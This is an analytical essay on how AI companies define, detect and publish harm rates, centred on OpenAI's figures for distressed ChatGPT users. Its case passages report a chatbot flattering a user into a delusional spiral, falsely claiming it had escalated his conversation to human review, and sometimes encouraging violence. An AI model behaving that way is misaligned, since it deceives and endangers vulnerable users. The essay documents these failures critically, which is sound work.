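# When an AI developer defines the harms, builds the detector and publishes the rates

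## How a harm rate is produced and where the producer's interest can enter

A harm rate is the share of a product's users, messages or views that involve a defined kind of harm. AI companies have begun to publish such rates for their chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that around 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Meta has for years published a comparable figure for harmful posts on Facebook and Instagram. Usually the company that sells the product also decides what counts as harm, builds the software that detects it, holds the records and chooses which results to publish. Outsiders seldom have the conversations they would need to calculate their own rate, so the company's figure tends to be the only one available.

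A harm rate is closer to an estimate from a medical screening programme than to a count. People make a series of decisions to produce it, and some of those decisions could have doubled or halved the result. Most are defensible and a few are unavoidable, but the company has a stake in nearly all of them.

### From conversations to a percentage

Harm rates are calculated from deployment data, the records of how people use a released AI product, mainly their conversations. Before counting harm in these records, someone has to write a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories with rules for what counts as each. A rule for suicidal intent might cover only explicit statements, or it might also cover a user who talks about saying goodbye and giving away a pet. The narrower rule produces a lower rate, which helps a company that faces lawsuits or a regulator.

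Such rules can leave out a lot. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of the two reporters' articles on Meta, quotes internal documents about scam advertising. Singapore police had given Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people in Singapore. Meta staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The others, according to a presentation, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The police chose the examples, so the 23% may not hold for scams in general. Still, a scam rate based on Meta's rules would have left out about three-quarters of what these police considered scams.

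*Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten corporate self-audits of generative models and found that they concentrated on hostile users in hypothetical scenarios and neglected real uses in education, creative work and public policy. A taxonomy with that focus has few categories for the harm a model does to people who meant no harm.

Next, people apply the rules to a sample of conversations. Their judgements are the reference labels used to check the detector, the classifier that sorts the remaining conversations. The company chooses the labellers, writes their instructions and settles their disagreements. An instruction to mark a conversation only when the signs are clear lowers the rate before the detector runs. Labellers who see the detector's verdict first may also simply go along with it. For this reason, reviewers labelled blind in *Incident-Data Robustness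 Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which tests a widely used list of AI security risks against recorded incidents. The classifier's precision, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, ranged from 93% in the best category to 13% in the worst, partly because it confused neighbouring categories. A company that quotes one average accuracy for its whole taxonomy hides this variation. The company also decides which categories get more engineering.

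Many detectors give each conversation a score, and the company sets the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. The right threshold depends on its purpose. According to the documents in the Pulitzer Prizes collection, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems estimated the probability of fraud at 95% or more, and charged suspected scammers below that threshold higher prices. That threshold may be sensible for banning paying customers who could be innocent, but using it to count scams would leave out even advertisers with a 94% probability of fraud, from whom Meta earns money.

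The developer also chooses which conversations to run the detector on. It may leave out business accounts, deleted chats or languages that the detector handles badly. If people in distress delete their chats more often than others do, leaving out deleted chats lowers the rate. Some published figures come from purpose-built tests instead of ordinary traffic. In the system card for GPT-5.1 (the safety document that accompanies a model), OpenAI explains that it built its tests around cases where existing models did not yet respond ideally, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Even with that warning, comparisons on such a test favor the newer model. Suppose two models each fail on a random tenth of difficult prompts, independently of each other. On a test set made up of the old model's failures, the old model scores zero and the new one scores 90%, though neither is better.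 Real models' failures overlap more than that, so the actual effect would be smaller, but in the same direction.

The denominator of a harm rate is the total it is a share of, such as all users or all messages. If a chatbot has a million weekly users who send 50 million messages, and a thousand users in crisis each send five messages that show it, the company can truthfully report a rate of 0.1% of users or 0.01% of messages. If a marketing campaign then brings in another million users, none of them in crisis, the share of users halves even though the same thousand people are still in crisis.

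In the last step, publication, the company decides which categories to release, when, and against which baseline. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most by outsiders, on how much detail they gave about topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. On a scale from 0 to 3, first-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the method, because a search for studies of bias finds studies that measured bias, whereas a developer's report gets a zero for every topic it skips. Developers used to report environmental impact fairly consistently, so they evidently knew how to do it, but that reporting declined sharply after the third quarter of 2023. This decline is harder to attribute to the method. The team also interviewed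 ten people from model developers. One said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay".

### The arithmetic of rare events

Harms of this kind are rare, and with rare events small errors in the detector produce large errors in the rate. Four quantities are enough to see why. Prevalence, *p*, is the true share of cases. The flagged rate, *q*, is the share that the detector marks. Sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of true cases that the detector catches, and specificity, *Sp*, is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Flags come from true cases that the detector catches and from harmless cases that it marks by mistake, so

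q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Suppose 0.1% of a million users are true cases, and a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. It catches 800 of the 1,000 true cases and wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,000 users. That makes 1,799 flags, a rate of about 0.18%, which is nearly twice the true rate. Precision is only about 44% (800 out of 1,799), so most of the flags are wrong despite the high specificity. OpenAI notes in a footnote that when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

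Laboratory accuracy figures can hide the problem because developers often test on sets where half the examples are harmful. The detector in this example would have a precision of 99.9% on such a set. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) contains a real case in which GPT-4.1 judged whether the output of language models was covertly manipulative. Its precision was high when half the examples were manipulative but collapsed when 5% were.

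If sensitivity and specificity are known, anyone can work back from the flagged rate to the prevalence. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out the derivation, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Multiplying out the formula above gives q = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp). Subtract the last term, divide, and the result is

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

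With the right values, the formula turns 0.18% back into 0.10%. If the company believes that its specificity is 99.95%, which is only 0.05 percentage points too high, the corrected estimate becomes about 0.16%, some 60% too high. If it assumes 99.8%, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which at least shows that the assumption is wrong.

To find out whether the detector's specificity is 99.9% or 99.95%, the company could run it on 10,000 conversations that reviewers have confirmed as harmless. It should expect ten false flags at 99.9% and five at 99.95%, but chance alone can easily produce a gap of that size. Edwards and colleagues think that a lack of good information about sensitivity and specificity is perhaps the largest obstacle to using the correction. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant people in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test, and the correction lowers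 this to 2.4%. But the specificity figure came from 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The correction also assumes that the test performs the same on the new population as it did in the validation study, which is a strong assumption for a chatbot whose users and topics change every month.

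Sensitivity takes even more work to measure, because the missed cases are somewhere among the unflagged ones. In the worked example, a reviewer would have to read the conversations of about 5,000 unflagged users to find one miss. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a study of abusive discussions on a site for programmers, did roughly this. Its reviewers read 4,800 conversations that a language model had labelled non-toxic and a validation step had not queried, and found four toxic ones. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate was 0.023% to 0.213%, or 230 to 2,130 missed cases per million such conversations.

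In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They show that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For the detector in the example, the crossover is at a prevalence of about 0.5%. They also warn that an apparent improvement may come from the judge's errors.

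The easiest way for a company to lower its published harm rate without reducing harm is to raise the detector's threshold. If the company raises it until the false positives disappear and sensitivity drops to 50%, the published rate falls even though nothing has changed among the users.

| Per million users, 1,000 true cases | True cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Flagged rate | Precision |
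|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold (Se 80%, Sp 99.9%) | 800 | 999 | 0.18% | 44% |
| Higher threshold (Se 50%, Sp 100%) | 500 | 0 | 0.05% | 100% |

The flagged rate has fallen by about 72%, and the company could correctly describe the new detector as more precise. A reader who has only the two flagged rates will think the product has become much safer. Someone who also knew both detectors' sensitivity and specificity could correct for the change, since 0.05% divided by 0.5 is 0.1% again.

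### When one company writes the definitions and builds the detector

All of this arithmetic depends on the definitions. Sensitivity is the share of true cases caught, and the taxonomy defines what counts as a true case.

Suppose independent clinicians would count 1,000 people in a million as at risk, but the company's taxonomy covers only explicit statements, which 600 of them make. The detector catches 540 of the 600 and flags nobody else. The company tests the detector against reference labels that follow the taxonomy and finds a sensitivity of 90% and perfect specificity. It correctly applies the Rogan–Gladen correction for detector error and publishes a prevalence of 0.06%. By the clinicians' standard, the prevalence is 0.1% and the sensitivity is 54%. The accuracy check doesn't count the other 400 people as missed cases, because the labellers followed rules that left them out.

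A company that writes the taxonomy and also builds the detector can pass every accuracy check it sets itself. It would do less damage if it did only one of these jobs. If outsiders wrote the taxonomy, their labels would include the missing 400, and the company's detector would visibly fail the test. If outsiders built the detector, they would have to use the company's definitions, but they would read conversations by people who are plainly unwell and fit no category, and they could report that.

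Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from the social sciences that separates these questions. Under it, researchers first turn a broad idea, such as "text that demeans a social group", into an explicit definition, and only then build an instrument, such as a classifier, to measure it. People can then debate whether the definition captures the idea separately from whether the instrument matches the definition, and those with no technical training can join the first debate. In their example, a team lists the linguistic patterns that make a text demeaning, and people with disabilities might then point out that the list lacks a pattern they know well, being called "inspirational". Testing against the team's own labels would not have revealed that omission. Wallach and colleagues call validation against labelled data a "very narrow definition of validity", and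 they observe that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the instrument, which leaves outsiders only the code to dispute.

Training a model on the same taxonomy used to measure it can make the harm rate less reliable. OpenAI says that its taxonomies describe both ideal and undesired model behaviour, and that it uses them to teach the model and then to track its performance. It makes sense to train and grade a model by the same standard, but Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If the taxonomy lists a crisis hotline number as part of a good answer, training will produce a model that gives the number, and the score will rise. It will rise just as much when users have already called the hotline and wanted something else. The flagged rate for users may also fall if people learn that a certain phrase brings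 up the hotline message and stop using it.

Goodhart's law also applies to tests run by outsiders, once a company knows what they are. Documents in the Pulitzer Prizes collection describe how Meta staff realised that Japanese regulators were searching its public library of advertisements as a "simple test" of its record on scams. Staff identified the search terms that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted what looked fraudulent. They described their target as the "prevalence perception" of scam ads. A few months later they reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from the platform. His reply is fair in that the deletions removed real scams, but the searches no longer showed how common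 scams were on the rest of the platform, and the regulators did not know that.

### Deliberate distortion, motivated choice and honest error

The range runs from honest error, which would have happened even if nobody had cared about the result, to deliberate distortion, which means choosing a method in order to mislead. In between, people choose among several defensible methods, and their hopes for the result decide which one they pick, sometimes without their noticing. The Japanese clean-up, if Reuters describes it correctly, is close to the deliberate end, since people acted on the test because it was being used as the test.

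Language models often misclassify content without anyone intending it, and these errors can work against the company's interest. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), models that judged sentences one at a time often classified 60–70% of them as harmful when the true share was 10–40%. They rarely missed a harmful sentence, but often fewer than 30% of the sentences they flagged were harmful. A company that used such a detector without correcting for these errors would make its product look far worse than it is.

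Motive can affect how a team responds to its first result. If the first run gives an alarming rate, such as 0.18%, the team might read the flagged conversations, find that more than half are false alarms and raise the threshold. That is good practice, but if the first run had given 0.05%, the team probably wouldn't have looked for the 500 people the detector missed, because finding each one means reading thousands of harmless conversations. Every correction is honest, yet the final figure is still too low because the team looked for mistakes only when it disliked the result.

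In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several wordings of each prompt, then used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. Someone free to pick the model and the wording could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and could hide 98.1% of the real differences. Reasonable choices made without any intent to mislead still led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, even with the best models in the study, which were of the GPT-4o generation and well behind today's. Missed differences were more common than false positives.

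These figures do not apply directly to harm rates. Baumann and colleagues counted how often a result crossed the threshold of statistical significance, and results near that threshold flip easily, whereas a prevalence estimate would move gradually up or down. But they also observe that a manipulated analysis and a legitimate one look virtually the same afterwards, and a reader of a published harm rate faces the same problem. It is therefore more useful to ask when a company fixed its method and how many others it tried than to ask whether it is honest. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tested.

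### Interests that push rates up

A company sometimes has reason to want a high harm rate. A high rate can justify a product change that users dislike, or closer monitoring of their conversations. It can also help a safety team get funding or improve the company's reputation for candour. If the company publishes a high rate before a fix, it has more room to show progress afterwards.

Meta's interests may have influenced how it treated its internal estimate that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and other banned goods. When Reuters published the figure, Meta spokesman Andy Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the company had later found that the true number was lower, because the estimate included many legitimate ads. He said the estimate was made to validate planned spending on safety work. Meta may have used an estimate that was too high because it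 supported the budget, or it may have disowned a sound estimate once it became embarrassing. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Stone declined to provide an updated figure.

Amazon's case is better documented. The company scans public web data for known child sexual abuse material before training AI models on that data, and reports any matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) stated that it had reported 1,098,047 possible instances in 2025. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, and Amazon retracted the other 99.60%, which were false positives. According to its transparency report, Amazon had scanned billions of items, so the scan's specificity must have been above 99.9%, even though only about one report in 250 was correct.

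A spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) said that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. This is understandable, because a missed image could do terrible harm and a false report has almost no consequences for the sender. The burden fell on NCMEC, which received the reports. It counted more than 1.5 million with some link to generative AI in 2025, and 1.1 million of those came from Amazon and contained nothing NCMEC could act on.

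The choice of category can mislead readers as much as the choice of threshold. NCMEC's reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI". In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford's Riana Pfefferkorn explains that companies tick it for images made by an AI model, but also for users' prompts and for old images found in training data. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked. Amazon sent 380,000 of them, none of which concerned AI-generated material. The New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill cited its article. The misunderstanding lasted about six months, until Bloomberg reporters asked what the number meant. Nobody seems to have intended it, but Pfefferkorn points out that it made Amazon's products look uniquely dangerous when the company was screening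 its data.

### The case for developer-run measurement

The most obvious reason to let developers count harms, despite their interest in the result, is that they have the data. A developer knows which model version answered, what the same user wrote last week and which safeguards were active. Reuel and colleagues criticise developers' reports but conclude that only developers can authoritatively report on matters such as the origin of training data, the labour behind content moderation and the cost of computing.

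Developers can also pay for expertise. OpenAI describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, more than 170 of whom contributed to its work on distressed users. Few university groups could assemble such a network. A developer can measure harm rates within days of a model update and change the model in response, while an outside study may take so long that the model it describes is no longer in use.

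Privacy is perhaps the strongest argument for keeping this work inside the company. People in crisis did not write to a chatbot so that researchers could read their messages. Measuring sensitivity makes the problem worse, because a reviewer may have to read the private conversations of thousands of people with nothing wrong to find one person the detector missed. Internal review at least limits how many strangers read these conversations.

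These are good reasons to run the detector where the conversations are. They matter much less for who writes the definitions, since that requires no access to chats, or for whether independent clinicians label a small sample without seeing the detector's output. Clinicians outside OpenAI reviewed its definitions, but the company recruited them.

Amazon's false reports show both the advantage and its drawback. According to Pfefferkorn, the reports to NCMEC contained neither the files nor the digital fingerprints that had triggered them, so NCMEC could not have found the error on its own. Amazon's reviewers eventually found it. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before, in January 2026, when it already had most of the million reports.

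## OpenAI's figures on distressed ChatGPT users

OpenAI published its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users on 27 October 2025. At the time, a family was suing the company over their teenage son's suicide. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that OpenAI had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, objected that Altman had offered little evidence (*Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times essay). OpenAI had good reason to show progress, and it put a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short of its standards in the subtitle of its post. But the post also includes figures that probably make the company look worse.

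### The weekly rates

OpenAI divided users' distress into three areas and estimated how many people showed signs of each in a given week. The headcounts in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* are based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Area | What OpenAI counted among users | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Possible signs of a mental health emergency | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
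| Suicide | Explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding up the headcounts would count some people twice, since one person can show signs of more than one kind of risk.

OpenAI defined its two suicide rates differently. The user rate includes only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation, which means thinking about suicide without necessarily planning it. Someone who writes that their family would be better off without them, and says nothing more explicit, may add to the message rate but not to the count of 1.2 million users. That count would be higher under the broader definition, perhaps much higher, but OpenAI did not publish the broader figure.

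In the other two areas the definitions seem to match, so the two rates together give a rough idea of how many messages showing signs of the problem each affected user sends. If the average user sent 50 messages a week, a user with signs of psychosis or mania would send about seven that show them, and an emotionally attached user would send about ten that show attachment. OpenAI left out the average number of messages, so the real figures could be quite different.

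The psychosis rate may also cover less than it appears to. OpenAI's taxonomy includes milder signals such as isolated delusions, but the 0.07% refers to possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania, so a user with one firm delusion and an otherwise orderly life might not count. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times report in which mental health professionals responded to Altman's remark that serious problems affect "a very small percentage" of users. They thought OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. Both figures could be right, because their range describes how many people might be vulnerable, while OpenAI's rate describes how many users showed acute signs in one week.

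These rates don't measure whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. Many of the people counted would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. Platformer cites a survey in which 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 reported serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a year and one age group, so it can't be a baseline for a weekly rate among users worldwide, but it suggests that many people with such thoughts never mention them to ChatGPT.

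### How far detector errors could move the rates

OpenAI says in a footnote that its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. OpenAI does not say how many false positives it tolerates or what share of unsafe conversations the system catches. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical supplement released the same day, would have been the natural place for these details, but it covers only tests of the model. It contains no error rates for the detector behind the prevalence estimates, and no account of how many conversations OpenAI sampled, from which weeks or in which languages.

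Those missing numbers could change the result a great deal. Suppose the 0.07% for psychosis or mania is the share of users that the detector flagged, and that the detector catches half of the true cases. Its specificity would have to be at least 99.93%, because false flags can't outnumber all flags. If its specificity is 99.95%, about 400,000 of the 560,000 flagged users are false alarms, and the true number of cases is about 320,000. If its specificity is 99.99%, only about 80,000 are false alarms, and the true number is about 960,000. The second estimate is three times the first, although the two detectors differ by only four false alarms per 10,000 users without either condition. OpenAI may have corrected for these errors before publishing, but it doesn't say so.

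OpenAI acknowledges the uncertainty in general terms, calling the rates its "current best estimates" and warning that they may change materially as it refines its taxonomies and methods and as its users' behaviour changes. The user population was also changing quickly. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites an earlier OpenAI statement that by May 2025 ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. A detector that works well on American English may do worse on the way people elsewhere, a growing share of users, describe despair.

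OpenAI also warns that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones", so a lower rate next year would not by itself show that fewer users were in distress. The usual remedy is to run the old and new methods on the same data for a while and publish both results. OpenAI did something similar when it wrote new tests of the model for the October update and also ran them on the August version.

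### Three measures of improvement

OpenAI's evidence that ChatGPT now responds better comes from real conversations, automated tests and clinicians' ratings, which do not all use the same baseline. For the first two, OpenAI compared the version of GPT-5 that it deployed on 3 October with the 15 August version. The clinicians compared the October version with GPT-4o, an older model.

| Area | Real conversations, compared with August GPT-5 | Automated test, August to October GPT-5 | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
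|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% fewer non-compliant responses | 27% to 92% compliant | 39% fewer undesired responses |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer |

Converting the automated test results into reductions in failures makes them easier to compare with the other columns. On the mental health test, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. Failures fell by 61% on the suicide test and 94% on the emotional reliance test. The gains on mental health and emotional reliance are large partly because OpenAI built those two new tests around cases where existing models fell short.

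The addendum contains two older self-harm tests, which show smaller gains. Failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% on the test about suicidal or self-harming intent, and from 19.5% to 11.0% on the one about instructions for self-harm. Those are reductions of a little under half, compared with 61% in the post. The post's starting score of 77% can't come from either test or an average of the two, since the August model scored above 80% on both. OpenAI must have used another test or grading method, which it doesn't describe in the addendum.

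The post and the addendum also give different descriptions of what appear to be the same scores. In the post, 92% and 97% are the shares of responses that comply with "desired behaviors". The addendum lists 92.6% and 97.6% under a metric called "not_unsafe", for which a language model checks only that the response contains nothing OpenAI's policy prohibits. A response can pass this check and still be a poor answer to a distressed user.

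Journalists sometimes misread the tests in the other direction. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that OpenAI admitted ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. The 9% evidently comes from subtracting ChatGPT's 91% score on the suicide test from 100%. OpenAI had filled that test with difficult conversations, so ChatGPT's real failure rate could be far below 9%. An absolute rate for real conversations would have prevented the mistake, but OpenAI didn't publish one.

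The clinicians' ratings are probably the best of the three measures, because people judged the responses and GPT-5 had no direct part in the grading. They are also the least favorable to OpenAI, which is odd because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which should be easier to beat than the August GPT-5. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* credits the August GPT-5 with meaningful improvements, including fewer non-ideal responses in mental health emergencies. If the October version produced 65% fewer failures than the August version, and the August version was already better than GPT-4o, the clinicians should have found a reduction of more than 65%, rather than the 39% to 52% they reported.

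One innocent explanation is disagreement among the clinicians. OpenAI reports that they reached the same verdict on a response 71% to 77% of the time. Random disagreement makes any two models look more alike. If each clinician gave the wrong verdict 15% of the time, two of them would agree on about 75% of responses. At that error rate, if the true share of undesired responses fell from 50% to 17.5%, a 65% reduction, the clinicians' ratings would show a fall from 50% to about 27%. That is a 45% reduction, close to what they found.

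A less comfortable explanation is that OpenAI trained the model on its taxonomies and then graded it by the same taxonomies, so the model improved more by the company's standard than by the clinicians'. The conversations the clinicians rated may also have been harder. OpenAI could narrow down the explanations by asking clinicians to rate the August GPT-5 on the same conversations, or by publishing the automated grader's scores for the responses the clinicians rated.

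The 71% agreement figure is less informative than it seems, because raters can often agree by chance. If two raters each approved 80% of responses at random, they would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't publish a chance-adjusted figure. More importantly for the weekly rates, the clinicians were judging the model's responses. The prevalence estimates depend on judging whether a *user* is showing signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, and OpenAI published no figure for how often experts agree on that.

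Some outside evidence supports the claim that the model improved. A New York Times article, listed on the MIT Media Lab's website as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that researchers at the lab found the newer model significantly better in conversations that mimicked mental health crises. The lab had worked with OpenAI before, so it was not completely independent, but it did not depend on OpenAI's taxonomy the way the company's own graders did.

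### What counts as a compliant response

The reductions of 65% to 80% refer to responses that "do not fully comply with desired behavior under our taxonomies", so any departure from the taxonomy's ideal for that kind of conversation counts as a failure. OpenAI says its tests rate responses on multiple safety conditions. A reply that expresses concern but doesn't suggest professional help might therefore count as one failure, the same as a reply that encourages a suicide plan. If nearly all failures are of the milder kind, OpenAI could have eliminated 65% of them without reducing the worst ones, and the published percentages would be the same as if it had removed the worst ones first.

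The reductions are also reported without a starting rate. A 65% reduction leaves 7 bad responses in 100 if there were 20 before, but fewer than 1 in 100 if there were 2. For suicide, the reduction reflects both the new model and "additional safeguards". OpenAI had also begun to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so some of the improvement may come from changing which model answers.

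The taxonomy's idea of a good answer is also open to dispute. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people. The model thanks the user, explains that it can't replace real people, and asks what makes conversations with it feel easier or better. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his boyfriend works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, objected that the closing question invites the user to compliment the chatbot and keep talking. A clinician might defend it as a way to learn why the user finds people difficult. Either way, a grader that follows OpenAI's taxonomy would probably mark the response as a success, and the compliance rate would not reflect the objection.

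The measure does not cover what happens to the user afterwards. A user may attempt suicide after a fully compliant response, or call a friend after one that falls short. The New York Times, as quoted by Slashdot, found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI can say how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because the newspaper had no way to know how many similar cases it had missed and OpenAI had no data on outcomes for its hundreds of millions of users.

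Two months before the post, Psychiatric Times (2025) complained that chatbot companies "do not carefully surveil or transparently report adverse consequences". OpenAI has since answered part of that complaint by monitoring conversations and publishing some information about them, but it has not reported consequences. Researchers at Stanford who studied transcripts of severe chatbot-related delusions recommend that companies share anonymised records of adverse events with independent researchers and public health authorities. They want the records to include uncertain and borderline events, which would let outsiders see what a company does and does not count as an adverse event.

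OpenAI's October post gives no separate rate for violence against others, a harm that also appears in the Stanford transcripts. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. Because the researchers looked at severe cases, these percentages don't describe ordinary use. OpenAI explained that it had started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and that its suicide work already dealt with the most acute form of depression. Those priorities are sensible, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with them.

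### The Allan Brooks transcript

Adler has tried to check OpenAI's monitoring from outside the company, using the conversations of one user who gave him permission. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had invented a form of mathematics that could take down the internet. The transcript is more than a million words long.

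Adler ran part of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built for an earlier study and released publicly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a set of 25, each of which uses a language model to look for one emotional cue. Some look for signs of loneliness or dependence in the conversation, and others for chatbot behaviour such as using pet names. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness.

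These percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT in general. Adler chose the conversation because it had gone badly, and neither Zeff nor Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, reports how often the same classifiers flag an ordinary conversation. If they also mark half the messages in a chat about gardening as unwavering agreement, the 85% figure is much less striking. The MIT Media Lab cautions that the classifiers are imperfect and may miss nuance.

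Adler showed that OpenAI already had tools that reacted strongly to this conversation. "If someone at OpenAI had been using the safety tools they built," he wrote, "the concerning signs were there." He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal was disconnected from the rest of the company's safety process. Zeff is more careful, saying it is unclear whether OpenAI was running safety classifiers on ChatGPT conversations at the time. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress.

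Brooks also tried to report the problem. ChatGPT generated repeated assurances that it had escalated the conversation for human review, but OpenAI later confirmed to Adler that it could not do this. When Brooks wrote to support staff about the psychological harm, they sent largely generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings. A company that counts harm only with a detector needs complaints like his to find out what the detector misses, but as far as Adler could tell, this one did not reach the safety team.

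According to the article on the MIT Media Lab's website, the study behind the classifiers gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed until reports of severe effects on users emerged months later. Those colleagues may have been right about the study, but OpenAI has since introduced break reminders and, as its later figures on teenagers show, has been less strict about evidence that the reminders work.

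### Calls for regular reports, and what OpenAI has published since

Adler welcomed the October statistics as a small step. His main objection, in DT Next, is that OpenAI gave no earlier rates of user distress, so nobody could tell whether it was rising or falling. He wants regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and points out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data regularly. OpenAI did compare the model's responses with August, giving actual scores for the automated tests but only relative changes for real conversations.

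Adler wrote elsewhere, in a passage Raicu quotes, that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". A schedule would help with this, because if OpenAI had to publish the same rates every quarter, it could not publish them only when they looked good. Adler also mentions that OpenAI admitted it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, before it released a version of ChatGPT in spring 2025 that reinforced delusions. He says such a test costs less than $10 in computing power. A quarterly report would not have revealed that problem unless sycophancy had been one of its categories.

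OpenAI has not adopted such a schedule, and no revised version of the three weekly rates seems to have appeared by December 2026. It did keep the mental health and emotional reliance tests, and included them in its safety documentation for GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The mental health test still covered isolated delusions, psychosis and mania, and the emotional reliance test still covered unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. These tests measure how a model responds to set conversations, so they can't show how many users are in distress.

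OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and mentions new tests that simulate long conversations, but it gives no new rates. If the October rates still held, the larger user base would mean at least 630,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Much of the update concerns lawsuits, since a California court had just combined mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding. Any new rate could become evidence in those cases, which may have made the company more reluctant to publish one, though it has not given this as a reason.

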